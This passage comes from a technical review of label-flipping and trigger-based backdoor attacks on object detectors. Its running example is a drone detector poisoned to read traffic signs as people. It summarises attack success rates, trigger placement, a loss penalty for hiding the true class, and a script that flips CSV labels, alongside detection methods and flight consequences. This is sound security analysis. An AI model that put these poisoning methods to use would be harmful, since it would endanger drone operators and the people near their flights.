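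Zhu and colleagues' images resemble the view from a high-flying drone. They conclude that detectors of tiny objects are vulnerable to wrong classes and inaccurate boxes but fairly robust to missing or extra labels, which lowered FCOS's mAP by less than 2 points even at a rate of 60%. Wrong classes lowered it by 2.1 points at 40%, so they did somewhat more damage at a lower rate. With 10% of the classes wrong, FCOS scored 16.5, higher than with clean labels, so differences of about half a point may be chance. Inaccurate boxes did far more damage, nearly halving mAP at a noise level of 30%.

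Zhu and colleagues also give results by class, including "person". With 40% of the class labels wrong, average precision for people fell from 4.5 to 3.9 in FCOS and from 6.3 to 4.1 in Faster R-CNN. Both detectors were poor at finding people to begin with, as one would expect at this size. The score cannot show how much of the decline came from real people losing the label "person" and how much from other objects gaining it.

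Wrong labels hurt FCOS most on rare classes. Average precision fell only from 24.5 to 24.2 for vehicles, a common class, but from 4.7 to zero for swimming pools. This agrees with the theoretical expectation that class imbalance makes a detector more likely to fail on a rare class. Faster R-CNN did not follow this pattern, losing 4 points on vehicles and only about 2 on swimming pools. With 30% of the class labels wrong, it had scored better on pools than with clean labels.

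Real mistakes are less random than these experiments assume, because annotators confuse things that look alike. Ryoo and colleagues note that MS-COCO annotators sometimes label the truck icon on a traffic sign as a truck. Pedestrian crossing signs usually show a walking figure, so an honest annotator could label one "person". An attacker who relabels only such signs could plausibly claim to have made the same mistake, and software that searches for label errors cannot distinguish the two cases. The attack would also be concentrated, since these signs resemble one another and differ from most others.

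Software makes such mistakes too. In *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, Chadwick and Newman (2019) used an existing detector to label new road footage for vehicle detection, and their examples of its errors include a mislabelled sign. A new detector trained on these labels had an average precision of 0.528 when tested against labels from the same automatic process, but 0.302 against a subset labelled by hand. The choice of images for the subset may explain some of the gap. The result still illustrates how test labels with the same errors as the training labels can make a detector look more accurate than it is.

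The detectors in all these experiments date from 2022 or earlier. Newer ones learn from more images before developers fine-tune them, which could make them more resistant to scattered label errors, so the percentages in the table may not hold for a drone sold in 2026.

### Flips in one direction

Chadwick and Newman also ran a test closer to an attack. They used KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car, and chose a share of the training images at random. In those images they replaced every label with the next class on the list, so all the relabelled cars got the same wrong label. This flipped about 25% of the labels in every class, including cars, in one run and about 50% in another.

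Average precision for cars fell from 0.629 with clean labels to 0.506 with 25% wrong labels and 0.385 with 50%. Deleting boxes did less damage, and the detector still scored 0.518 with half of all boxes missing. Deleted boxes leave the detector fewer examples to learn from, but false labels also push it towards wrong answers for objects it would otherwise have learned correctly.

The loss at 25% is larger than theory suggests for an ideal model, whose scores would fall equally for all clear cars and so hardly change average precision. One likely reason is memorisation. Chadwick and Newman trained their detector from scratch with 200 passes through 5,985 images, whereas Ryoo and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used the common schedule of 12 passes. Another is that the procedure probably labelled some objects of other classes as "car", which would add false cars to the ranking.

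The scores are also somewhat noisy. When Chadwick and Newman added invented boxes to a quarter of the images, the score was 0.560, and when they added them to half, it was 0.587, so more errors appeared to do less harm. A drop from 0.629 to 0.506 is much larger than that 0.027 difference. Chadwick and Newman report only the average precision for cars, not how many cars the detector assigned to the false class, so the attack success rate is unknown.

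Dahme reports a label-flipping experiment on a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. The attack relabelled trucks as cars in the training data. After 48 labels were flipped, or 0.5% of the roughly 9,600 recordings, the model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

The 0.5% figure understates the attack. The training data contained only about 182 trucks, so about 26% of the truck labels were flipped. In the running example, flipping 0.5% of the 24,000 boxes would change 120 labels, or 3% of the signs. Matching Dahme's 26% would take about 1,050 flips.

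Even a flip rate of 26% does not readily explain a success rate of 95.7%. A model that memorised its training data would be expected to misclassify about 26% of the trucks, and an ideal model would misclassify hardly any clear ones. The attack works more easily on unclear recordings, as it does on blurred signs, but at this flip rate it would change an ideal model's output only for trucks that a clean model scored between 0.5 and 0.68 for "truck", with the rest of the score on "car". Nearly every truck would have to fall within that narrow range to produce the reported success rate.

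Dahme suggests instead that the 134 clean trucks left were too few for the model to learn a consistent representation of a truck. The dataset has fewer bicycles than trucks, about 220 in all, of which some 154 were in the training data if Dahme split each class in the same proportion. If 134 examples are too few, the model should have had trouble with bicycles even without an attack, though bicycles may be easier to tell apart by sound. Deleting the 48 trucks in one run and relabelling them in another would show how much of the effect comes from the false labels.

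Another possibility is that the clean model was already bad at recognising trucks. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, so a program that always answered "car" would be only about 3 percentage points less accurate than Dahme's model. If that model recognised every car, it correctly identified only about a fifth of the other vehicles.

The unchanged accuracy also suggests that the clean model recognised few trucks. If it had recognised nearly all of them, losing 95.7% should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Dahme considers a drop of that size too small to notice among the ordinary differences between training runs, but the reported accuracy did not drop at all. The other possible explanation is that the model happened to improve on other vehicles by the same amount.

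Dahme reports that the clean model classified approximately 0% of trucks as cars. Together with the accuracy figures, this could mean that it classified many of them as buses or trams, since moving a truck from one wrong class to another does not affect accuracy. That would be strange for a model trained mostly on cars. Dahme does not report how many trucks the clean model classified correctly or how it classified the rest, and without those numbers nobody can tell how much the 48 flips changed.

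The other runs don't remove the doubt:

| Labels flipped | Share of about 182 training trucks | Trucks called cars | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 0% | 87.6% |
| 48 | 26% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| 96 | 53% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| 192 | more than all of them | 95.7% | 86.4% |

The success rate does not depend on how many labels are flipped, as long as some are. It is as high with a quarter of the truck labels flipped as with all of them. The number of flips specified for the last run is ten more than the number of trucks in the training data, so either the counts are wrong or some of the flipped labels were in recordings set aside for validation and testing.

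The test set was also small. Dahme reports a success rate of 94.87% for one further run, which matches 37 out of 39 trucks, and 39 is half of the 78 trucks left over from training. Each truck then counts for 2.6 percentage points. In that run, Dahme also added a bright square to the pictures of the sound that the model received as input, and the success rate was the same with and without the square. That would happen if the model called almost any truck a car, for whatever reason.

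Dahme names the small number of trucks as a limitation. The experiment supports the idea that damage to a rare class can go unnoticed in overall accuracy, though this also follows from arithmetic. The experiment is weak evidence that a flip rate of 26% is enough to make a model misread a whole class.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that label flipping shows up clearly in ordinary accuracy scores. They used 8,000 training pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST and 8,000 of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format and also ten classes. They replaced a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels with random wrong ones.

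With 20% of the labels flipped, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90.1% to 83.0% accuracy on the digits. A linear support vector machine lost up to 6.6 points on the clothing. A random forest, which here takes a vote among 100 decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points on either dataset. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, so the others can outvote a tree that has fitted a false label. The theory also predicts that a good model will resist false labels spread this evenly over nine classes.

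The two studies differ mainly in which labels were flipped. Khan and Abusaqer spread the flips over all ten classes, so the damage appeared in the average. Their lowest rate was 5%, or 400 flips. The digits are about equally common, so each had about 40 of its roughly 800 labels flipped, and the random forest's accuracy dropped by only half a point. If an attacker had instead relabelled 400 sevens as ones, half of the sevens would have carried a false label, the point past which even an ideal model would read sevens as ones. The forest's good result at 5% does not show that it would withstand a directed attack with the same number of flips. Khan and Abusaqer tested neither a directed attack nor deep networks.

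### Label flipping on networked drones

In federated learning, several devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Each device trains a copy on its own images and sends the changed weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result for the next round. The method suits drones that collect footage in different places. However, an attacker who controls one drone can change the labels stored on it, which the server cannot access.

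Ottun tested this on the ground with ten Raspberry Pi 4 boards, small computers similar to those in some drones and delivery robots. Each board held a tenth of the TrashNet pictures, and together they trained a network with about two million weights. Ottun flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels on one, four, seven or all ten boards. The model trained without flipped labels had an accuracy of 73.6%.

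| Boards with flipped labels | Accuracy with 5% flipped on each | Accuracy with 30% flipped on each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 70.1% |
| 4 | 62.9% | 59.3% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 43.1% |
| 10 | 50.3% | 36.6% |

One poisoned board did little harm because the server averages that board's changes with those of nine clean boards. Even with 30% of the poisoned board's labels flipped, only 3% of all labels are wrong.

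The losses with many poisoned boards are harder to explain. Flipping 5% of the labels on all ten boards made 5% of all labels false and lowered accuracy by 23 points. Flipping 15% on four boards made 6% of all labels false but lowered accuracy by only 10 points, to 63.9%. The number of poisoned boards seems to have mattered more than the number of false labels, although the boards had equal shares of the same dataset.

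Other attacks at the 5% level gave nearly the same result on all ten boards. Accuracy was 46.3% with blurring, 49.4% when something covered part of each poisoned picture, and 51.5% with steganography. Invisible data in one picture out of twenty seems unlikely to lower accuracy by 22 points, so something else about the poisoned runs, such as how the software loaded or processed the data, may have caused much of the drop.

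The increase from 5% to 30% is more informative, because any such fault would presumably affect both runs. On all ten boards, accuracy fell by a further 13.7 points with label flipping, more than with any of the image changes (4.9 with blurring, 3.3 with covered pictures and 0.3 with steganography). Ottun reports overall accuracy and does not state which classes were relabelled as which, so the experiment does not show whether the model learned to mistake one kind of litter for another.

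Ottun repeated the tests with split learning, in which the devices and the server each hold part of one network. The clean model scored 53.7%, much lower than in the earlier tests. Flipping 30% of the labels on all ten boards lowered the score to 43.7%. Some runs with a single poisoned board scored slightly higher than the clean model, so small differences mean little.

The same part of the thesis proposes AntiVenom, a way to detect poisoning without access to the images, the labels or the model. It assumes that poisoned data cause larger corrections to the weights during training and so change the computing load on the device. In a preliminary test, Ottun poisoned 5% to 20% of the data by covering parts of some pictures and flipping labels, then trained a traffic-sign classifier on a Raspberry Pi. The device ran hotter as the poisoned share rose, and training took longer. The classifier's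 only classes were types of traffic sign, so the test could not show whether poisoning makes a model label a sign as a person.

AntiVenom records figures such as processor load and memory use while a device trains. An algorithm marks the moments at which these figures shift abruptly, and the number of shifts divided by the training time gives an index C. The operator measures C once with the device idle and once during training on clean data, and the difference between the two serves as a threshold. For device k, the method then computes

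$$D_k = \bigl|\,C_k - |C_{\text{idle}} - C_{\text{clean}}|\,\bigr|$$

Suppose the index is 0.10 when idle and 0.30 with clean data, so the threshold is 0.20. A device that again measures 0.30 has a D of 0.10 and passes. A device that measures 0.45 has a D of 0.25, which exceeds the threshold, so a second program decides whether the device is poisoned.

With D as its only input, this program was right 76% of the time on average in the federated tests, and 80% when it also received C and the model's accuracy and loss. How good these scores are depends on the share of cases that were poisoned. If it was three quarters, a program that labeled every case "poisoned" would be right 75% of the time. The operator must also be sure that the data for the first measurement were clean, and a victim of label flipping may wrongly believe they were.

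In *Federated Learning-enabled Network Incident Anomaly Detection Optimization for Drone Swarms*, Kostage, Adepu and colleagues (2025) tested label flipping on AERPAW, a US research platform for drones and wireless networks. Two to five drone nodes trained a shared model while following flight plans, partly in emulation, and a fixed ground node averaged their updates. One node was malicious and flipped 33% or 66% of its labels.

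The models in this study classified network traffic as normal or as part of an attack, using two public datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices. A false label marked harmless traffic as malicious or the reverse. The models did not process images, so their errors did not affect what the drone identified as a person.

The attack that Kostage and colleagues describe requires little knowledge of the learning system. They assume that the attacker has broken into one drone's file system during flight and knows that the drone takes part in federated learning, but doesn't know the model's design or how the server combines the updates. A script searches a folder for .csv files, looks for a column named "Label", swaps ones and zeros in a share of the rows, and overwrites the original file. If there are more than two classes, it flips the labels of the rarest class.

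Kostage and colleagues report their label-flipping results only as curves over three rounds of training. They conclude that adversarial training, in which the model also trains on deliberately distorted inputs, was their best defence, but that it worked less well against flipped labels than against noise added to the traffic data. The 91.1% accuracy they highlight in their summary is for the noise attack. In their detailed results, that figure is for a run that combined adversarial training with a second defence, while adversarial training alone reached 85.8%.

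Their measurements of computing load offer some support for Ottun's observation that poisoned training takes longer. With a third of the labels flipped and no defence, training time rose from 172 to 221 seconds on stationary drones and from 204 to 232 on active ones. These are single figures with no margin of error, and peak processor use rose by only a few percent.

Kostage and colleagues also trained an object detector on the same platform, to put the drones' computers under a heavy load. They used YOLOv8, a common detector, and VisDrone, a large set of drone footage with boxes around pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles. Training on active drones took 10,124 seconds. They did not change the VisDrone labels. The attack script would not have changed them anyway, because it looks for a column called "Label", and YOLOv8 normally reads its annotations from plain text files that have no such column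 and begin each line with a class number.

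## Training experiments that tie the wrong label to a visual trigger

If a detector classifies every traffic sign as a person, a developer who tests each class on correctly labelled images will notice. An attacker can avoid being noticed by adding a trigger, such as a sticker, to some of the signs in the training images and relabelling only those signs "person". The trained detector should then classify signs with the trigger as people and all other signs correctly, so it can pass a test on images without the trigger.

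In theory, a detector can learn both rules, just as flips concentrated on stop signs don't change how it labels other signs. Suppose the attacker in the running example marks and relabels 400 of the 4,000 signs. The flip rate is 0.1 over all signs, but 1 among marked signs and 0 among the rest. An ideal detector would therefore give a clear marked sign a "person" score of 1 and a clear unmarked sign a score of 0. If the attacker instead flipped 400 labels at random, without a trigger, every clear sign would get a score of 0.1.

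### Four outcomes

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defined four things that a trigger can make a detector do. The target class in the main tests was always "person". The researchers trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, and assumed that the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset but has no access to the training.

| Outcome | Change to the annotations | Images altered | Attack success rate |
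|---|---|---|---|
| One object misclassified | marked objects become "person" | 30% | 59–88% |
| All objects misclassified | every object in a marked image becomes "person" | 30% | 47–76% |
| Object invented | a new "person" box appears around the trigger | 10% | 95–98% |
| Object hidden | the boxes of marked people disappear | 20% | 55–80% |

A marked sign read as a person belongs in the first row. The attacker changes the class but not the box, as in a plain label flip, and also alters the image. An invented person belongs in the third row and requires an extra box, so an attacker who can change only class names could not produce it. A drone's depth camera may help distinguish the two errors, because it will find a solid object where the detector has misread a sign, but perhaps only flat road where the detector has invented a person.

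Making the detector report a person where there was none succeeded most often. For this, the detector only has to learn what the trigger looks like, whereas to cause a misclassification, the trigger has to outweigh the appearance of a real object. Misclassifying single objects worked less well on MS-COCO than on PASCAL VOC (63% against 88% in Faster R-CNN). Chan and colleagues attribute this to the many small objects in MS-COCO, which the detector misses with or without a trigger.

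These figures include very few signs. PASCAL VOC has no class for signs, and MS-COCO has one only for stop signs. Chan and colleagues relabelled stop signs along with everything else in the altered images, but they report one success rate for all classes, so the rate for signs is unknown.

The false detections had high confidence scores, averaging above 0.86 for misclassified objects and above 0.95 for nonexistent people. In the ideal case, an untriggered attack with a flip rate of 0.6 would give false person detections a score of 0.6, so an operator could remove more of them by raising the confidence threshold.

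Chan and colleagues also trained detectors on poisoned MS-COCO data and then fine-tuned them on clean PASCAL VOC images. The success rate for making a detector report a nonexistent person stayed above 92%, but the rate for making it misclassify a single object fell to about 18%, varying by class from 38% for cars to 5% for televisions. They suggest that the trigger loses its effect for classes that look different in the two datasets. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded detector on clean drone footage might therefore remove much of a sign-to-person backdoor by accident, but probably not a backdoor that produces detections of nonexistent people.

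### Marked objects with two labels

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies counted a misclassification attack as successful whenever the detector reported the target class, even if it also reported the true class for the same object. So they added a second measure, the true detection rate, which is the share of marked objects whose true class the detector still reports.

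Researchers repeated the misclassification attack from *BadDet* on MS-COCO with three detectors: Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DINO, a transformer-based detector unrelated to the DINOv2 image network. Each detector assigned the target class to more than 99% of the objects marked with the trigger. Faster R-CNN also assigned the true class to 45% of these objects, DINO to 58% and FCOS to 76%.

Dunnett and colleagues attribute the double labels to how detectors match predictions to objects during training. Faster R-CNN and FCOS match several overlapping predictions to one object, so the false label's effect spreads across all of them and some keep the old class. DINO and YOLOv5 match a single prediction to each object, which concentrates the effect. The traffic-sign results fit this explanation, since DINO and YOLOv5 produced far fewer double labels, but DINO's 58% on MS-COCO fits it less well.

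The same attack had a success rate of 63% in the original Faster R-CNN experiment on MS-COCO, compared with 99% in the new one. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of test objects. Chan and colleagues calculated the rate over all objects outside the target class, including those too small to detect. Dunnett and colleagues left out objects whose shorter side was less than about 40 pixels, because the trigger on them would have been smaller than 4 pixels. They also started from pretrained weights and used a different trigger.

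Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone can reliably replace the true class only in DINO and YOLOv5, and only if the attacker alters more than half of the images. The attack in the running example doesn't need to replace the true class, because a planner that reacts to any "person" entry will react even if the sign also has the entry "traffic sign". When they put the trigger at random places on traffic signs, poisoned data alone produced the target class on 83% to 94% of marked signs across four detectors. In these runs they poisoned 30% of the images, the same rate as in the earlier study. YOLOv5 reported the true class on only 8% of the signs, so replacing the true class may not always require altering half of the images.

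Their own method, BadDet+, removes the true class by changing the loss as well as the data. It adds a penalty for every prediction that overlaps a marked object and still gives a high score to the object's true class:

$$P = \sum -\log\bigl[1-\sigma(z-\tau)\bigr]$$

Here z is the raw score for the true class, τ is a threshold, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If τ is 0, a raw score of 3 adds 3.05 to the loss and a raw score of −3 adds 0.05. Training therefore lowers the true class's score wherever the trigger appears and has little effect on unmarked objects.

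On MS-COCO, this reduced the share of marked objects that kept their true class to about 3% or less, and the attack's success rate was at least 97%. On YOLOv5, adding the penalty made the attack weaker than using poisoned data alone. Dunnett and colleagues think YOLOv5's ordinary loss already suppresses the true class strongly, so the penalty adds little and may destabilise training.

The method assumes an attacker who controls the training, such as a cloud service that trains models for customers or a supplier of pretrained weights. An annotation contractor could not use it.

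### Triggers that move, change size or turn

A sticker on a real object can appear anywhere in the camera image, at any size and from many angles. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for DETR, a transformer-based detector that outputs one box per object. They first trained it on images with a trigger always in the top-left corner and every object relabelled "person". The attack succeeded in 85% of test images when the trigger was in that corner. When they moved the trigger in steps across the whole image, the average success rate fell to 4%.

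The attack's success also depended on the trigger's size. In another test, they trained the detector with a trigger 50 pixels wide, and the attack succeeded 87% of the time at that size. The rate dropped to about 70% when they enlarged the trigger to 100 pixels and to less than 10% when they shrank it to 10 pixels.

Liu and colleagues then trained the detector with photographs of a mug taken from several angles and inserted at many positions and sizes. The success rate was 85% in the original corner and 83% on average over the whole image. Moving the trigger therefore lowers the success rate mainly when the training images always show it in one place.

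The drop to 4% probably overstates the difficulty of attacking signs. A sticker on a sign appears wherever the sign does, so its position and size vary in the training images without extra effort by the attacker. The results in *BadDet* support this. When Chan and colleagues placed the trigger at random positions on the objects during training and testing, the success rate was 88%, the same as with a fixed position. Dunnett and colleagues overlook this experiment when they write that all earlier attacks tested only one position.

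Attacks that hide objects are more sensitive to the trigger's position. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) describes an attack that shrinks the annotated boxes of marked objects to zero width and height, so that the detector learns to ignore those objects. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, its success rate in YOLOv5 fell from 65% with fixed trigger positions to 23% with random ones. In Faster R-CNN it was only 4% even with fixed positions. Their conclusion that poisoned data alone is often insufficient holds for this attack, which does not raise the question of double labels.

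The formula Liu and colleagues give for targeted misclassification in *DETOUR* counts an image as a success if at least one object in it is misread. In a street scene with ten objects, one misread object is enough, so their 83% success rate is easier to reach than it would be if each object were counted separately.

It is also unclear which dataset produced the main results. Liu and colleagues name MS-COCO, but one pass through the training data took them about 77 seconds on a single graphics card. With MS-COCO's 118,000 images, that would be more than 1,500 images a second, which is implausibly fast for DETR. They used the much smaller PASCAL VOC in preliminary tests, and some of the later results may also come from it, in which case those results include no signs.

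The attacker in this study chooses the model and controls all of its training, then publishes it for others to download. Liu and colleagues poisoned 30% of images for misclassification and 70% for hiding objects. They digitally inserted photographs of a real mug, so their tests did not include the effects of distance, lighting and motion on the mug itself.

### Backdoors with correct labels

Some backdoors need no false labels. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) altered training images from MS-COCO but left the annotations unchanged. To make a detector report objects that aren't there, they put the trigger on real objects of the target class, so that the detector learned to associate the trigger with that class. To make it miss objects, they put the trigger in the background, so that it learned to associate the trigger with the absence of objects.

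The experiments covered YOLOv3, YOLOv8, DETR and Faster R-CNN. When the trigger was present, the poisoned detectors detected a nonexistent hair dryer in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with at most 0.4% for clean detectors. Hair dryers are rare in MS-COCO, so marking all of them meant altering only about 190 images, or 0.16% of the total. The poisoned detectors' mAP on clean images fell by less than one point.

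Hiding objects required many more altered images. With 10% of the training images altered, the success rate was 94% in YOLOv3 and 86% in YOLOv8. Cheng and colleagues altered every training image for DETR and Faster R-CNN, but the success rates were still only 51% and 77%. They tested only objects at least five times as wide and as tall as the trigger.

The same approach might produce false detections of people from a dataset whose labels are all correct. However, Cheng and colleagues tested only hair dryers, toasters and scissors as the falsely detected objects, and they did not try to turn one class into another. "Person" is the most common class in MS-COCO, and many people in the training images would still appear without the trigger, so the detector would be less likely to learn to rely on it.

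An inspector would have no false label to find in such a dataset, but might notice a visible patch in the altered images.

### From edited images to real stickers

In most of these experiments, researchers digitally inserted the trigger into both the training and test images. Zhao, Lang and colleagues point out that such attacks are weaker in the real world because they depend on image editing. A printed sticker may look different from its digital version because of shade, glare, blur or the camera's processing.

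In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used objects such as sticky notes and flower stickers as triggers. Their 44 videos, which contain over 32,000 frames, show road signs with triggers filmed from a moving car and cars with triggers filmed from a drone. The attacks aimed to make detectors label give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. They found that training on digitally edited images did not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors, although it does on image classifiers. They then developed another method, Morphing, which they report was remarkably successful.

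Dunnett and colleagues used the same sign videos and found nearly the opposite. When they trained with triggers at random positions, the *BadDet* attack, which relies on edited images, succeeded on 73% to 98% of the physically marked signs. Morphing succeeded on 14% to 67%. They ran both attacks in their own training set-up, which may have favored one of them, so the disagreement is unresolved.

The 98% came from Faster R-CNN, which also reported the true class on more than 99% of the signs, so it listed almost every marked sign twice, once under each class. This detector had lost more accuracy on clean images than any other in the *BadDet* runs. It may have started to report the target class on signs in general. Counting its errors on unmarked signs in the same videos would show whether the stickers were responsible.

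BadDet+ was also less effective with physical stickers. With the trigger placed at random positions in training, its success rate was 87% to 97% on digitally marked signs and 67% to 86% on signs with physical stickers. The detector reported the true class on 5% to 17% of the digitally marked signs and 19% to 40% of the physical ones.

Other researchers use whole objects or events as triggers. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) describes about 11,800 images and video frames in which ordinary T-shirts and hats trigger the detector to drop the box around a nearby person. *Phantom* describes a backdoor that responds to interactions between objects and exploits non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. This backdoor reportedly works in physical scenes too. These studies make physical triggers more plausible in general,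 but neither tests a trigger that makes a detector label a sign as a person.

### Triggered and untriggered flips compared

The studies assume attackers with very different levels of access, so their success rates are not a ranking of methods:

| Attack | Attacker controls | Images altered | Loss of clean mAP | Success with digital triggers | Success with physical triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
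| Chan and colleagues, single objects misclassified | images, labels | 30% | under 10% of the score | 59–88% | not tested |
| Chan and colleagues, person invented | images, labels | 10% | under 10% of the score | 95–98% | not tested |
| Cheng and colleagues, hair dryer invented | images | 0.16% | 0.1–0.9 points | 92–99% | not tested |
| *BadDet* misclassification repeated on signs by Dunnett and colleagues | images, labels | 30% | 5.0–7.8 points | 83–94% | 73–98% |
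| Dunnett and colleagues, BadDet+ on signs | images, labels, training | 50% | 1.8–6.0 points | 87–97% | 67–86% |
| Liu and colleagues, all objects misclassified | model, data, training | 30% | about 2 points | 83% of images | not tested |

The two rows on signs use random trigger positions. In both, the target class was another type of sign, not "person". A detector may confuse two signs more easily than a sign and a person, so these rates may be too high for the running example.

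When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the *BadDet* attack on signs, Faster R-CNN's accuracy on clean images fell from 55.3 to 47.5 mAP, although in theory a trigger leaves that accuracy unchanged. The drop was large enough for a developer with a clean version of the detector to notice. An untriggered attack that makes the detector misread most signs would still be much easier to find.

In one *DETOUR* experiment, Liu and colleagues made the trigger too faint for the detector to learn to recognise reliably. The detector then assigned the correct class to only 40% to 60% of the objects in clean images, compared with over 90% when the trigger was easy to see. Because it could not reliably distinguish marked objects from unmarked ones, the false labels also affected how it classified ordinary objects, much as they would in an attack without a trigger.

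A triggered attack also needs only enough falsely labeled examples with the trigger for the detector to learn it, rather than false labels on more than half the signs. How many it needs depends on the detector and the trigger. Most of these studies used high poisoning rates, so they don't establish a minimum. Dunnett and colleagues found that the success rate of BadDet+ rose steadily as they increased the share of poisoned images from 1% to 30%, so smaller attacks had some effect too.

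Using a trigger has two disadvantages for the attacker. First, someone who can edit only the annotation file cannot add stickers to the training images. FLIP plants a backdoor through labels alone, but Dey and Islam tested it on small images without bounding boxes. Second, the attacker or a helper must mark real signs near the drone's route. Marking signs lets the attacker choose where the drone mistakes a sign for a person. An untriggered flip needs nobody on site but affects every sign the drone passes.

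### Marked signs seen from a drone

The most obvious problem for a drone is size. Suppose its camera has an 80-degree field of view and the software shrinks each frame to 640 pixels across. A sign 0.75 metres wide then covers 40 pixels at a distance of 7 metres and 14 pixels at 20 metres. A sticker one tenth as wide would cover 4 pixels at 7 metres and less than 2 at 20.

At 20 metres, the sign would therefore be too small for Dunnett and colleagues to have included it in their tests. Their success rates apply to the last few metres of the approach. At 5 metres per second, the drone would cover the last 7 metres in 1.4 seconds, so a false person detection that depends on a legible sticker might come late. A camera with a longer lens, or software that processes the full-resolution image, would extend the range.

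Altitude also changes the viewing angle. A drone looking down at a sign from 60 degrees above the horizontal sees both the sign and its sticker at half their normal height. From directly above, it sees only the sign's edge. Training on several views, as in *DETOUR*, might help the attacker at moderate angles, but it cannot help when the sticker is out of the camera's view.

Zhao, Lang and colleagues mention a backdoor triggered when an object is rotated to a certain angle, though few kinds of object can rotate that way in real life. When a drone banks, every sign in its picture tilts unless a gimbal holds the camera level, so the drone could set off such a trigger by accident. This might expose the backdoor during test flights.

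The closest measurements come from drone videos by Doan and colleagues. The drone flew about 20 metres above moving cars at roughly 20 km/h, with the stickers on top of the cars. A video on their project page shows marked cars detected as motorcycles. This is evidence that a physical trigger can work from that height, but a car is several times larger than a sign and its roof faces the camera. They filmed their traffic signs from a car, at distances of 10 to 60 metres.

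In *Adversarial attacks on object detection systems*, Buhrii (2023) planted a backdoor in a YOLO detector for armoured vehicles in satellite images, which, like drone footage, show objects from above. Upright signs are hardly visible in such images. None of these studies measured how often a detector on a drone reads a marked traffic sign as a person, and the rates for signs filmed from a car are a poor guide to the rates at higher altitudes.

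## Simulation: from a false person to a flight error

A detector that labels every traffic sign as a person affects a drone's flight only if other software acts on those detections. Many drones have no such software. They use satellite navigation and inertial sensors to find their position and distance sensors to avoid obstacles, and none of these needs a class label.

### Which drone functions use detections

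PX4, an open-source program for flight controllers, can avoid obstacles without identifying them. According to the *Collision Prevention* page of its manual, PX4 divides the surroundings into 72 sectors and stores a distance for each. If the pilot steers towards an obstacle, it limits the speed so that the drone stops at a set minimum distance. A sign and a person 6 metres ahead produce the same stored distance, so a flipped label does not affect this feature. The feature also works only in Position mode, in which a pilot commands the movement, so it does not run during an automatic delivery flight.

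A label could still affect the flight through a companion computer, a second onboard computer that sends its own obstacle distances to the flight controller. A developer might program it to report people as closer than they are, so that the drone gives them more room. PX4 describes this companion set-up as currently untested.

Detections of people matter most near the ground. Amazon says its Prime Air delivery drone hovers about 13 feet (4 metres) up and releases the package only after checking that the area is clear of people, pets, vehicles and other obstacles. If the spot is occupied, the drone looks for another nearby. Amazon says the drone also scans for people when it has to land early.

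Research systems that choose landing sites follow similar rules. In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, a 2025 study of emergency landings, a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about pictures) ranks possible sites, then inspects a close-up of its choice. Its instructions are to confirm the landing if the surface appears flat, unobstructed and free of people.

*See&Say* (2026), a study of drop zones for delivery drones, scores each zone by its share of safe pixels and keeps the zones above a threshold, which ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 in the tests. Suppose a system like this marked every pixel in a "person" box as unsafe. A false person covering 6% of an otherwise clear zone would lower its score to 0.94, so the drone would reject the zone at a threshold of 0.95 but accept it at 0.90. Both systems illustrate rules that a false person could trigger, but they use general vision-language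 models that do not learn from a drone company's box labels, so flipping those labels would not affect them.

A drone that films or follows somebody also needs detections, because it has to tell its subject from everything else in the picture.

Before take-off, an operator can plan a route that avoids flying over people, so this need not be another such function. The FAA's *AMZ TPA Draft EA Appendix G*, part of a draft environmental assessment from the US aviation regulator, describes Prime Air flights that follow a predefined path and avoid roadways and public gathering places. Amazon computes these paths from a detailed model of the area. Amazon writes that the drone changes course in transit around obstacles such as chimneys, but such a rule would presumably work the same way for a traffic sign whether it was labelled a sign or a person.

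A drone that cruises above the rooftops and descends into a garden passes few traffic signs at close range. The running example assumes a drone that is more exposed to the attack because it flies low along streets and has special rules for people.

### Two errors from one flip

A flipped label can make the detector stop reporting a sign, report a person in the same place, or both. The second error can occur without the first because some programs list the same sign under both classes.

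Losing the sign is usually harmless, because a drone does not have to obey traffic signs. If the drone's job is to survey signs, the operator gets an incomplete inventory and may have to repeat the flight. Losing a sign could be dangerous for a drone that uses signs as landmarks where tall buildings block satellite signals. Without the landmark, the error in its estimated position keeps growing, and in a narrow street an error of a few metres can make the drone hit a wall.

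The effect of a false person depends on the drone's rule for people and on the surroundings:

| Rule for people | Harmless if | Costly if | Dangerous if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and hover | the drone soon resumes its flight | the drone waits for the sign to leave | another aircraft follows closely |
| Detour | the space beside the path is empty | the longer route drains the battery | an obstacle stands on the detour |
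| Abort the landing | another good site is close by | the package goes back | the drone has to land at once |
| Follow the person | the real person remains the target | the drone loses its subject | the drone flies too close to the sign |

Hovering until a person leaves works because people usually move on. A sign misread as a person doesn't move, so the drone waits until a time limit expires or the battery reaches its reserve. With a 30-second limit, twelve misread signs along a street would use up six minutes of flying time.

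A remote supervisor may not be able to correct the mistake. Amazon's flight monitors follow the drones on a map-like display without live video, so they could see that a drone had stopped but not that the supposed person was a sign.

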